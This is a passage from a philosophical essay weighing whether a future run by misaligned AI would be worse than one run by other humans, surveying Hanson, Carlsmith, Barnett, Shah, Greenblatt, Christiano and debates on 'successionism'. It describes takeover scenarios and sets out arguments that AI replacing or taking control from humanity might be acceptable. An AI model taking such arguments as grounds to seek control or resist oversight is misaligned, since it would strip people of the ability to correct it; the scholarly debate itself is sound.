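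Even an AI with values drawn at random from the human range would only do as well as a typical human in charge. Using the earlier scores of 0.2 for a typical human and 0.5 for humanity deciding jointly, such an AI would still be 0.3 worse for you than a joint decision.

Finally, the AI might miss the range altogether. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and let *B* be the score you should expect if so. If an AI inside the range is as good for you as a typical human, then *A* = (1 − *q*)*H* + *qB*, and the expected loss from having the AI in charge is

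*H* − *A* = *q*(*H* − *B*).

With *q* at one half and *B* at 0, you lose 0.1 if *H* is 0.2, and 0.4 if *H* is 0.8.

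## The view that the same worry applies to other humans

In Grace's argument, *H*, the score you should expect from a future run by other humans, depends on your opinion of other people. There are two different reasons to put it low. The economist Robin Hanson argues from history that human values change so much that our distant descendants would share few of ours even if nobody ever built an AI. He concludes that we should be less afraid of AI in particular. Carlsmith finds that the premises behind the fear of AI also seem to give us reason to fear other people's values. He concludes that much of what we should fear is unchecked power, whoever holds it.

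### Descendants who want other things

Value drift is change in a society's guiding values from one generation or kind of mind to the next. Hanson expects a lot of it, for three reasons. Culture can make humans value very different things, as anthropologists have documented. Cultures have changed greatly over the past hundred thousand years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. And he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, a thousand years' worth of change would take twenty years, so people could live to see more powerful successors with largely different values.

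In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson explains what drives the change. Groups with different customs compete, the customs of successful groups spread, and which customs succeed depends on circumstances. When foragers became farmers, they acquired farmers' values. Over the past few centuries people have grown richer and have partly gone back to foragers' tastes, such as travel, art and promiscuity, though at work they still accept hierarchy and obedience. He thinks argument has had little to do with any of this. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, his partner in one of the conversations, protests that this isn't true of him.)

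Grace suggests to Hanson that the values that change are mostly means to other things, and that core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that nobody can say which values are the core ones. You might not mind if people forgot a particular song so long as they still liked hip hop, or lost hip hop so long as they still liked music, or lost music so long as they still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed for skill. He sees no principle for deciding where in this series to stop.

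*H* depends heavily on how broadly you define what you care about. If you care about music as such, you could lose a lot through drift, but if you care only that somebody enjoys something difficult, many futures would satisfy you, perhaps including some that AI systems run.

### How a sudden takeover differs from the default

The AI story that most worries Hanson's readers is one in which a single system rapidly improves itself, conquers everyone, and kills us because its values have changed along the way. Hanson lists three differences between this and the future he expects by default:

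- The descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. He doubts that this can matter much.
- The change happens much faster, which he finds implausible.
- One AI takes over, rather than a whole world of new minds, so it is less likely to respect the property of the humans it has overtaken.

In the default future, older minds might at least retire and live off their investments. Hanson admits that even this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. One reader objected that Hanson doesn't highlight an important difference, the death of all humans. That difference is important, but it concerns the violence of the transition rather than the worth of what comes afterwards.

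Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, raises the same worry about humans in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By his summary, they argue that how a mind evolved or was trained is little guide to what it will want in new conditions. For example, it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, or sex with contraception. They conclude that an AI will end up wanting strange things and, because minds that feel joy or embody value are rare, probably won't have such a mind. Hanson objects that this argument would "prove way too much". Selection and training will also shape our human descendants, so the same reasoning implies that they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves.

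Some people told him that the difference is how fast values change. He replied that culture can also change values quickly, and that he doesn't see why the number of years should matter rather than how much happens to the creatures living through them. Others told him that humans are less pliable than AI systems, and he replied that culture makes us quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to value change among humans because they consider culture minor compared with DNA.

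If that is their view, they can reply that farming and industry changed what people are proud and ashamed of without removing either emotion. By Yudkowsky's genetic argument, nearly all humans inherit such emotional machinery whatever their culture, and an AI need not have it. But this reply works only for descendants whose brains resemble ours. Hanson also expects genetic engineering and, eventually, human minds that run on computers and that someone could edit directly, and these could change the inherited machinery itself.

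Hanson's objection to the book is also in tension with his historical argument. The objection works only if we are confident that changed human descendants would have worthwhile lives, but in the historical argument he stresses how alien they would be to us. He can hold both views because his standards are unusually generous. According to Lantz, he would rather have descendants who spread across a million galaxies with very weird values than a civilisation that stays in the solar system, keeps its descendants from changing and slowly decays. Someone with narrower standards could accept his whole historical argument and rate both the human future and the AI's poorly.

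### Whether the Greeks would approve of us

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat AI systems as outsiders to hate and control merely because they differ from us. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, splits this accusation into the claim that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and the claim that future humans will be less like us than people assume.

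Hanson expects AI systems to think roughly as humans do because companies will build them for roles that humans now fill, and he expects law and social incentives to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because being trained for a place in the human economy doesn't show that a system has human-like values. A system could do an accountant's job perfectly for the sake of almost any goal. Carlsmith also doesn't think Hanson can assume that laws against killing or dispossessing humans will keep working once AI systems have most of the hard power.

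He takes the claim about future humans more seriously, though he thinks Hanson may overestimate how much the ancient Greeks would dislike our values after reflection. Mowshowitz agrees, and expects the average ancient Greek to get over the initial shock, see much that is good in our world, and eventually endorse the abolition of slavery. Hanson points out that we have stopped worshipping the Greek gods, defer less to our elders and put romance ahead of family duty. Mowshowitz answers that much ancient worship was a sort of transaction, and that a Greek would give it up after learning that Apollo had nothing to offer. He says he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC.

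On that judgment, Mowshowitz loses rather little from four thousand years of drift in values. But ancient civilisations couldn't redesign minds or rearrange galaxies, so it's hard to know how they would have applied their values to such choices.

But Carlsmith says that if Hanson is right, and our descendants' values will drift until their world is worthless to us, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek *more* control over it. Hanson would ask, aren't we glad that the Greeks didn't make us more like them? Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad that their makers didn't give them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

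He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more Greek. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preserving it would have defeated his own deeper aims. But Hanson can't rely on this argument, because he denies that reason did much to change values. If the Greeks would approve of us on reflection, the drift was not much of a loss to them, and if they would be horrified, they had a reason to prevent it.

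Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what future people value, but he thinks Hanson is wrong to call it brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't altered anyone's mind, because Sally never existed.

According to Lantz, Hanson also replies that trying to reduce the risk of drift is neither feasible nor fair. Our ancestors took the same risk with us, he argues, and descendants should be able to choose some of what they become. Fairness is a reason for restraint, but it doesn't make the outcome better by your values. If control is infeasible, *H* is low even if you would like to raise it.

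### Children and machines

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who has argued that misaligned AI might be no worse than humans by utilitarian standards, discussed how far the comparison with descendants goes. Shah began with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that fit humanity's general moral concepts, and that a thousand of them, including Shah's own, are found among humans. If a future aligned with humanity weights these equally, Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI instead has a random selection of *S* sets from the million. The chance that Shah's is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if so its weight is 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore

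(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000,

however many sets of values the AI has. The model is deliberately crude, but it explains why someone who likes their own values should not, other things being equal, want a fresh draw.

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about the next generation of humans. We don't know what they will value either, and although they will inherit our moral concepts, an AI that learns from human writing probably will too. If Shah trusted them because they will be human, he would have to believe that moral values are largely innate, which Barnett considers poorly supported. Shah might instead trust them because we have seen many past generations. Barnett's answer to this was that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so a utilitarian might expect it to vanish again.

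Shah agreed that it would be pretty bad if future generations thought the only glory was in war, believed they had a duty to enslave their foes, and could act on this throughout the reachable universe. But he expects his values to correlate more with those of future humans than with a misaligned AI's, because he shares much more background with them. This could hold even if values aren't innate, since a value can be useful in many human cultures but not in a culture of AI systems. For example, tenderness towards infants suits any society whose members start life helpless, but it may not be useful to programs that begin as finished copies.

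To test this, Barnett brought up genetically engineered people, people uploaded onto computers, and conscious aliens of human-level intelligence who arrive through a portal. He considered all of them less like us than our children will be, but didn't think any would clearly make the world worse by impartial utilitarian standards. He added that if utilitarian values were fragile enough for such changes to destroy them, we shouldn't expect future humans to keep them either. Shah was mostly unworried about the engineered and uploaded people, because he still expected their values to correlate highly with his. He thought the aliens were more worrying than a misaligned AI of human-level ability, since we would have less control over them, but less worrying than misaligned AI in general, which might be superintelligent. He said he had barely thought about these cases.

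Shah's answer seems right about our children, but it is less reassuring about the distant descendants Hanson has in mind, because even a small loss in each generation adds up. Suppose a value has a 99% chance of surviving each generation and never returns once lost. It then has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. Many small changes over human generations might therefore end up as far from our values as one large change caused by AI replacing us.

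But Shah doesn't expect the chain to be so long. He thinks that if AI soon starts to improve itself rapidly, people may be able to choose future values much more deliberately than they do now through culture. That would limit the drift, but *H* would then depend on which people chose.

### Fragility between one person and another

Carlsmith's "An even deeper atheism", from January 2024, starts from a strong form of extremal Goodhart, on which a future optimised for slightly wrong values is no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. (The "atheism" of the title is distrust of nature and of other minds as sources of good outcomes.) The argument needs no assumption about how values change over centuries. Carlsmith points out that, as he states it, it is completely general, because it sets no minimum size for the error and doesn't require the slightly wrong values to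 belong to a machine. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning from a culture, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for the argument not to apply to them.

Some humans endorse outcomes that Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruined value. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with having wonderful experiences in a machine cut off from reality. If they still held these views after reflection, they would be roughly like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's perspective.

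Carlsmith next compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering. They often think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, and they could easily work together on pain relief. But Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would seek bliss and the negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

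The distance between two people's values doesn't determine how much each would lose in a future shaped by the other's values, and sometimes only one of them would lose anything. A classical utilitarian would score the negative utilitarian's empty universe at 0. But a strict negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering matters, would have no complaint about a universe of bliss that contained no suffering. (The own-values scale can't represent this person's values, because they think an empty future is as good as any future could be, so 0 and 1 would be the same point.)

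People who agree even more closely might still disagree about what to create. Futurists use the word "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians dividing, after long reflection, into those who want hedonium-1 and those who want hedonium-2, which embody slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If Yudkowsky is right that the value of mutated happiness falls off rapidly, each group should regard galaxies filled with the other's hedonium as nearly worthless.

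Selfishness produces conflict even between people with the same tastes, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. A natural answer is that people can satisfy their selfish desires with modest resources, and that their more impartial values will then decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis, and asks why, if it helps with humans, developers couldn't also give an AI desires that are easy to satisfy.

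In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith applied the same worry to people you love. He described superintelligent versions of you and your mother, each with the power to maximise their own utility function, and asked whether the universe she made would be as empty of value to you as one full of paperclips. One reply is that humans, unlike AI systems, come to agree on reflection. He thinks this is an unstated assumption in much of the discussion of AI risk, but says he has not yet heard an argument for it.

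The same reasoning applies to your own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion might permanently change what you value, at least slightly. The own-values scale uses your values on reflection, so it allows for changes that come from thinking well, but not for a change caused by indigestion. If the values in charge have to be exactly right, the only person who could safely rule the universe is you as you are now.

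Carlsmith treats this conclusion as absurd and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view. But he argues that several commitments behind Yudkowsky's account of AI risk have a "momentum" towards it: that sufficiently clever agents seek power, that something will optimise the future intensely, that value is fragile under such optimisation, and that no objective moral truth would lead everyone to the same values on reflection. He thinks all of these are open to question in many ways, but someone who accepts them without qualification needs a reason why they apply to AI systems and not to other people.

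### Agreement that holds only in familiar cases

Carlsmith and AI Impacts both quote the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of how people can get along so well if their values really do diverge this much. In his view, everyone forms a moral outlook from the same familiar cases, so moral systems mostly agree about those cases. They all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, he says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

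He uses surveys of happiness to show how the divergence can stay hidden. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and these cases don't settle which of the three the word refers to. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and never find out that they mean slightly different things by the word.

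The same conflict exists inside one person. Alexander says his own moral intuitions are an attempt to follow all the lines at once, so wherever the lines diverge, following any one of them to its end seems repugnant to him.

Alexander also notices that moral divergence may be worse than the statistical pattern he started from. The person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms, but their arms are still strong. If values worked like this, other people's ideal futures would be less than perfect for you but still good. But Alexander thinks a universe of euphoric nerve tissue is abominable from a religious point of view, not merely second-best. The case for a very low *H* requires this more drastic kind of divergence, and we can't infer how common it is from the familiar cases on which people agree.

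AI Impacts uses this divergence to argue that AI could be dangerous even if it isn't misaligned. Even if every AI did exactly what its users wanted, the result could be a catastrophe by most other people's values if AI gave much more power to some people or groups, such as the utilitarian or the Christian in its example.

The argument depends on people still disagreeing after reflection, and on AI empowering some of them much more than others. If AI empowered everyone equally, the utilitarian and the Christian would have to bargain, because neither could impose a future on the other. If power is concentrated, better alignment brings the future closer to 1 for whoever controls the AI, and its value to everyone else depends on how much they agree with that person or group.

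### Unchecked power

Carlsmith himself concludes that much of the trouble comes from imagining *any* agent that becomes dictator of everything within reach and optimises it to the limit. Checks and balances already let people live together without a common utility function, so he suggests thinking of the alignment problem less as a problem about values and more as one about the balance of power.

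He doesn't think this makes it easy. AI might destroy existing balances, and having many AI systems doesn't solve the problem by itself. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may trade and compromise, but the resulting world will still consist of office supplies. In the Stanford lecture he adds that competition rewards power, so whoever is willing to sacrifice something good for more power is more likely to win. People with good values don't need to rule, but they do need enough strength to protect what they care about.

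He would also draw on the habits people have developed for living with others who want different things. You have no right to interfere if your neighbour spends his weekends in his backyard on a hobby you consider a waste of time, but you may step in if he is torturing someone there. Hanson also relies on law and property to let people with different values coexist. The two disagree about whether such protections would survive a large shift of power to AI.

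A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepts that you should expect poor treatment if every powerful agent is indifferent to you, but denies that adding powerful agents who don't share your values is always bad for you. If it were, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, since each newcomer reduces your relative power. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. This argument is good when applied to life under a working balance of power, where newcomers also bring inventions and trade. It is weaker when applied to the distant future, where what matters, judged by your own values, is who decides how to use the galaxies.

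### The premises that have to go

Someone who thinks that a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future, but who worries much less about other humans' values, must defend the difference in one of two ways. They can give up the claim that *any* small difference ruins the future and argue instead that the danger comes from missing components of value, but then some errors in an AI's values are harmless too. Or they can keep the claim and add that humans converge on reflection. Every AI error would still be ruinous, but the comparison then depends entirely on a convergence that, in Carlsmith's view, nobody has yet defended. He also thinks that if differences between humans turn out to be harmless under extreme optimisation, that would suggest which differences in AI systems are harmless.

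Hanson has to give up something different, either the suggestion that we have no reason to resist value drift or the idea that human descendants are misaligned in the sense people fear. If drift will make the future worthless by our values, we have a reason to resist it, unless, as he could argue, resistance is hopeless or unfair. If our descendants' strange lives will be worth a lot to us, our descendants aren't misaligned in that sense.

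Drift alone also doesn't show that AI is no worse. If *H* is low, you could lose little to an AI that leaves the universe worthless, but an AI that created vast suffering could score far below 0. To rule that out, Hanson needs his other claim, that AI systems will inherit values much like ours. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for that claim.

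## The view that a future run by misaligned AI could have as much moral value

The scores *A* and *H* measure futures by one person's values. Some people who defend misaligned AI instead use an impartial moral theory, which is supposed to give everyone the same answer. They usually choose total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives and counts a unit of welfare equally whether it belongs to you, a stranger or a machine. Hedonistic utilitarians define welfare as pleasure minus pain, and preference utilitarians define it as the satisfaction of preferences.

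By this standard, an AI whose goals are nothing like yours could still produce a good future. If it filled galaxies with machines that love sorting gravel, you might score that future close to 0 because the sorting seems pointless to you, but a hedonistic utilitarian would count every machine's happiness. The two scores are sure to agree only if you would be a total utilitarian on reflection. For anyone else, an impartial argument that the AI's future is as good as the human one does not change *A* or *H*.

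### Barnett's three standards

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asked how much alignment matters by three standards: a view that the survival of the human species matters in itself, a view that considers only the interests of people who are alive now or will be soon, and total utilitarianism. He concluded that alignment is clearly valuable by the first two, but that its value to a total utilitarian is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero.

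His utilitarian argument starts from the premise that powerful AI systems will presumably get what they want, whether or not we want the same things. Alignment then matters only if it leads to more welfare, and he considers two ways it might. Aligned AI systems might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create conscious beings.

Barnett sees little reason to expect misaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness evolved more than once and isn't a rare accident. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised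 processes at once, and a computer could do the same. Aligned and misaligned systems would probably learn from similar data, so Barnett doesn't see why only the aligned ones should feel anything. Even an AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them. He compares this to a person who wants a luxury watch, which isn't a noble goal either, but getting the watch can still do that person some good.

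Few humans are total utilitarians about creating conscious beings. People breed most farm animals for food, and they generally want to leave wild habitats alone regardless of how the animals there fare. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would mostly spend their wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. An AI trained on human writing would share many of our moral concepts, but it might lack some of the intuitions that make humans reject utilitarian conclusions. For instance, it might prefer an enormous population with modest incomes to a small, rich one.

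Shah replies that similar arguments can favor humans. Humans have utilitarian intuitions too, and an AI might lack those. An AI might also care less about reproduction than humans do, since most humans have at least one child. He thinks some humans are utilitarians presumably in part because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might not. Barnett answers that utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, whom he describes as less inclined to share other people's emotions. But Shah points out that nearly all humans have some of this kind of empathy, so variation among them is little evidence about minds that have none.

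Barnett also guesses that GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average human. Shah takes this as a sign that alignment work was succeeding, since developers try hard to make their models kind. Barnett and Shah may be imagining different systems. Barnett's argument is much stronger for an AI whose goals differ only slightly from what its makers intended than for one with goals that nobody would recognise.

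His other two standards give clearer reasons to value alignment. Nearly all humans want to go on living, so an AI that shared human preferences would probably protect both the people now alive and the species. However, he rejects the survival of the species as a standard because it favours one group of beings for no impartial reason. This standard could also lead someone to delay a cure for ageing by a century, while billions of people died, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

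Barnett does care about the people now alive. Aligned AI could cure their diseases and make them rich, while misaligned AI might kill them. But a long delay in developing AI would also harm them. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he estimates that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to about a billion early deaths. So he supports alignment work and mostly opposes pausing AI development.

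### An asteroid and an AI

Barnett often attacks the argument that almost everyone who could ever live would live in the distant future, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs nearly any delay in technological progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument famous under the name "astronomical waste". In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett objects that the argument applies better to an asteroid than to an AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, but an AI that killed everyone could settle the galaxies, and its civilisation might contain a great deal of welfare.

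One commenter told Barnett that accepting human extinction because the replacements would produce more welfare is close to Nazi thinking, and saw this as a reason to reject classical utilitarianism. Barnett replied that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but "not on a cosmic scale". So he too separates the harm to people alive now from the value of the long-run future.

Another commenter complained that Barnett offers no evidence for his strong claim that AI and human civilisations have comparable value. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment until we know more.

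But not knowing which future is better doesn't make them equal in expectation. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth twice as much as a human one or nothing, it is worth the same on average. If it is equally likely to be worth the same or nothing, it is worth half as much on average, although we are no more certain than before. Shah accepts that alignment work might be neutral or even harmful for a total utilitarian, but still expects misaligned AI to be less utilitarian than humans. He gives more weight to what we know about humans, which is that some of them are utilitarians.

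### Value that someone creates on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks Barnett focuses on the wrong source of value. In his comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he predicts that nearly all of the future's value will come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and very little from the ordinary economy, including the experiences of the AI systems that work in it. A computer designed to produce the best possible experiences could contain far more welfare than one designed to run a factory, even if the factory's software enjoyed its work.

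If he is right, it hardly matters that most humans are selfish or never think about morality. Many AI systems may be selfish or thoughtless too, and the comparison then depends on what the altruistic, reflective minority does among humans and among AI systems. He expects thoughtful humans to end up with views fairly similar to his own after long reflection, but he expects AI systems to agree with him less, because present training methods may give them complicated and rather arbitrary values that leave out things we care about.

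Barnett replies that if an AI makes itself blissfully happy for selfish reasons, a utilitarian should be as pleased as if it had created another happy AI out of kindness. Greenblatt answers that ten billion selfish people can enjoy only so much, so most of the universe's capacity for welfare will go unused unless someone wants to create more minds. Barnett sees this as another reason to doubt that alignment is best, since aligned AI might serve a small, rich human population while misaligned systems multiplied. Greenblatt thinks both populations would be negligible next to the minds that altruists would create on purpose. He also suspects that AI systems will want particular outcomes in the world rather than particular experiences for themselves.

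Agents who agree that good experience is what matters might still disagree about which experiences are best. Greenblatt guesses that the other agent's future could easily be worth a hundred times less per unit of computation by your standards, perhaps even less. Suppose humans devote 5% of the galaxies to experiences you consider ideal, while an AI devotes all of them to its own favourite experiences, which you consider 1% as valuable for the same computation. The AI's future would then be worth a fifth as much to you as the human one (0.01 against 0.05).

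The hundredfold figure is only a guess, and it is no longer clear that the comparison relies on an impartial theory. By the AI's standards, your ideal experiences might be worth a hundredth as much as its own. Greenblatt says he cares about what he would endorse on reflection, not about a simplified total utilitarianism, so he is again judging the future by his own values, and the question of fragility returns. A strict hedonist could insist that there is a fact about which experiences contain more pleasure, but then the AI might be right about which ones do.

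So Greenblatt's preference for human control depends heavily on his expectation that thoughtful humans will agree with one another. Barnett asks why we should expect humans to reflect, and why reflection should make them more altruistic. He thinks people often attribute such virtues to humanity without studying how humans behave. Greenblatt points out that many of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and he expects those fractions to grow. He also expects human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than in the last two thousand, so we can't infer much from the shortage of utilitarians today. That seems right, but it also makes the agreement he hopes for harder to predict. He concedes that his points don't make a clear and strong case that misaligned AI is worse.

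He argues that Barnett's view has an awkward consequence. If humans with aligned AI and a misaligned AI would both waste nearly all the value they could create, utilitarians should instead try to persuade humanity to hand most resources to an AI successor carefully built to have moral views that people can agree are reasonable.

### Corporations, children and good successors

In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano had considered when it might be right to hand over control to an AI. He warned readers not to confuse an AI that can suffer or flourish with an AI whose wishes it would be good to fulfil. We might have duties to the first kind, but the long-run future depends mostly on what the AI in charge wants. In the comments, he anticipated Greenblatt's view of accidental welfare. If an AI wants certain objects to exist, and they turn out to be conscious and happy, they probably still won't add much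 value, because nobody is trying to make them as happy as possible.

Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this comes from comparing AI systems to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists picture our automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, but one could also picture an automated PepsiCo spreading and maximising profit, or something derived from profit that no longer serves a purpose. He argues that no analogy can settle the matter, and doesn't claim that either comparison is good. He also worries that developers will learn to make systems that seem sympathetic. A company-like AI might be better than humans at seeming human. Barnett answers that even a profit-maximising AI could be conscious and enjoy its success. That is true,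 but it doesn't address Christiano's point about what the AI would be trying to create.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. Even so, he guessed that misaligned but good successors might recover about 25% of the expected value that we would lose by building misaligned AI. He added that further thought could change his estimate to 0% or to above 90%.

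To show that at least some misaligned AI would qualify, Christiano imagined people who simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than theirs. They then show the simulated beings the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would be swapping homes, which seems better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. But a ruthless civilisation would accept the new home and keep its old one. So Christiano would hand over control only to beings who would have given others the same chance, and he would run tests to find out whether they would. He called the plan "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical.

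The plan works as a thought experiment because it uses a process much like the one that produced us. Christiano doubts that small changes to the process, such as making the simulated planets 10% smaller, would matter much morally. He also appeals to the golden rule. If we wouldn't want aliens to sacrifice our civilisation for a slightly better chance of keeping their own, perhaps we shouldn't treat them that way either. He accepts that AI systems probably differ from us in ways that weaken this argument.

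One commenter objected that such a successor would be aligned, because anyone willing to give the simulated civilisation the universe must expect it to be more or less friendly, and whether that friendliness came from evolution or careful engineering makes no moral difference. Another commenter answered that Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, for an AI that is *trying* to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys you apples because it thinks you want them is aligned in this sense even if you prefer oranges. The simulated beings aren't trying to do what we want, so they aren't aligned in this sense, even if we would like the result.

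That answer settles the terminology, but the objection still has some force. A successor's future is good by your values only if it contains enough of what you care about. Some successors would be good, but that doesn't show that an AI with arbitrary goals would be one of them.

Christiano would still rather build aligned AI, because people could then take their time and hand over control later if they still thought it wise. When a commenter gave Barnett the same argument, he objected that it treats the judgment of the human species as special. He has a point, since the value of keeping that option depends on how well people would use it. But wrongly keeping control would be easier to correct than wrongly giving it up, because humans might never get it back.

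### Recent arguments about successors

The idea that AI should replace humanity is now called "successionism", a name that *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, credits to Andrew Critch. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could be just a tool for us. The article calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

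*Alignment and succession* distinguishes two proposals, and someone could support either without the other. Under "control" succession, AI systems steer the world in place of humans. Under "experiential" succession, AI systems are the only beings left whose lives can go well or badly. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a form of control succession. He proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He wants the systems to be aligned, coherent and well tested first, so he is not defending an accidental takeover by misaligned AI. His proposal is closer to the campaign that Greenblatt recommended to Barnett's allies.

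Carlsmith's proposal is milder still. In The Trajectory's interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he treats the successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI systems as tools that help humans think more clearly.

*Alignment and succession* opposes both kinds of succession with a story about a forest. A visitor offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that have more of every quality you can name, such as greenness or variety. You would refuse, because your list of qualities doesn't capture all that you like about the forest. The author thinks we are even less able to say exactly what is good about love or happiness, so an AI that maximised our definitions might lose what we valued. A commenter replied that plastic is a poor choice of improvement, and that he would be delighted to have a forest with trees as big as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing and no mosquitoes.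 The story is a good warning against maximising a crude definition, much like extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't rule out a better replacement.

The essay also says that people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they are its best possible occupants. This rejects the impartial standard. However, the commenter asks why an AI shouldn't claim the whole universe by the same reasoning.

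Critics can also argue on impartial grounds. *A case against successionism* relies on the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Evolution has improved our lineage from the primordial soup to modern civilisation. An AI that destroyed us would have a much shorter record of improving itself without help, so it would be more likely to stagnate or die out. This argument depends on when the AI's record starts. If an AI that learned from human writing counts as a continuation of human civilisation, it inherits the longer record.

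Alignment might have downsides from an impartial point of view. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines a world where humans are aligned to the interests of ants. In one version, the humans never develop science and presumably miss much else that we value. A superintelligence that served us might similarly fall short of what it could have become. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if developers create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to make them safe without mistreating them. These are reasons for a utilitarian to count the welfare of aligned AI systems too, but they don't show that misaligned systems would create more welfare.

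Fear of misaligned AI doesn't usually come from a belief that machines can't matter morally. According to survey figures in the comments on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, 22% of respondents in the effective altruism movement agreed that most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds, while about 47% disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

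### If AI systems are not conscious

Under hedonistic utilitarianism, a universe in which nobody feels anything is worth no more than an empty one. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could coherently argue for delaying AI on the ground that the systems won't be conscious. But he doubts that premise and says that people who want a delay rarely defend it.

Shah gives one reason to take the premise seriously. Octopuses and humans both evolved brains that had to handle learning and thinking together, and pleasure and pain may have been a solution to that problem. AI training usually separates the two. A separate procedure measures the system's errors and adjusts its internal settings, and the system never receives the error score as something it could feel. Shah gave a 20% chance that something like this explanation is right, but called the number very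 made-up.

Uncertainty about consciousness lowers the expected value of the AI's future but doesn't settle the comparison. Let *c* be the probability that AI systems are conscious, and let *r* be how much welfare their future would contain if they were, as a multiple of the welfare in the human future. If their future contains no welfare otherwise, its expected value relative to the human one is

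*c* × *r*.

Barnett considers the case where *c* is 0.7, in which the AI's future does as well as the human one if *r* is about 1.4. He thinks a civilisation of efficient, sophisticated minds might reach that. At *c* = 0.2, *r* would have to be 5. It might be that high if AI systems packed far more experience into the same resources, but establishing that would require an argument beyond agnosticism about AI values.

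An AI without feelings could also create beings that have them. If Greenblatt is right that most value comes from deliberate effort, the AI's goals matter more than whether it is conscious. An unconscious AI that had learned from human writing to care about happiness might create happy minds across the galaxies. But it would have no experience of its own to check its idea of happiness against, so it might unknowingly create minds that describe happiness but feel nothing.

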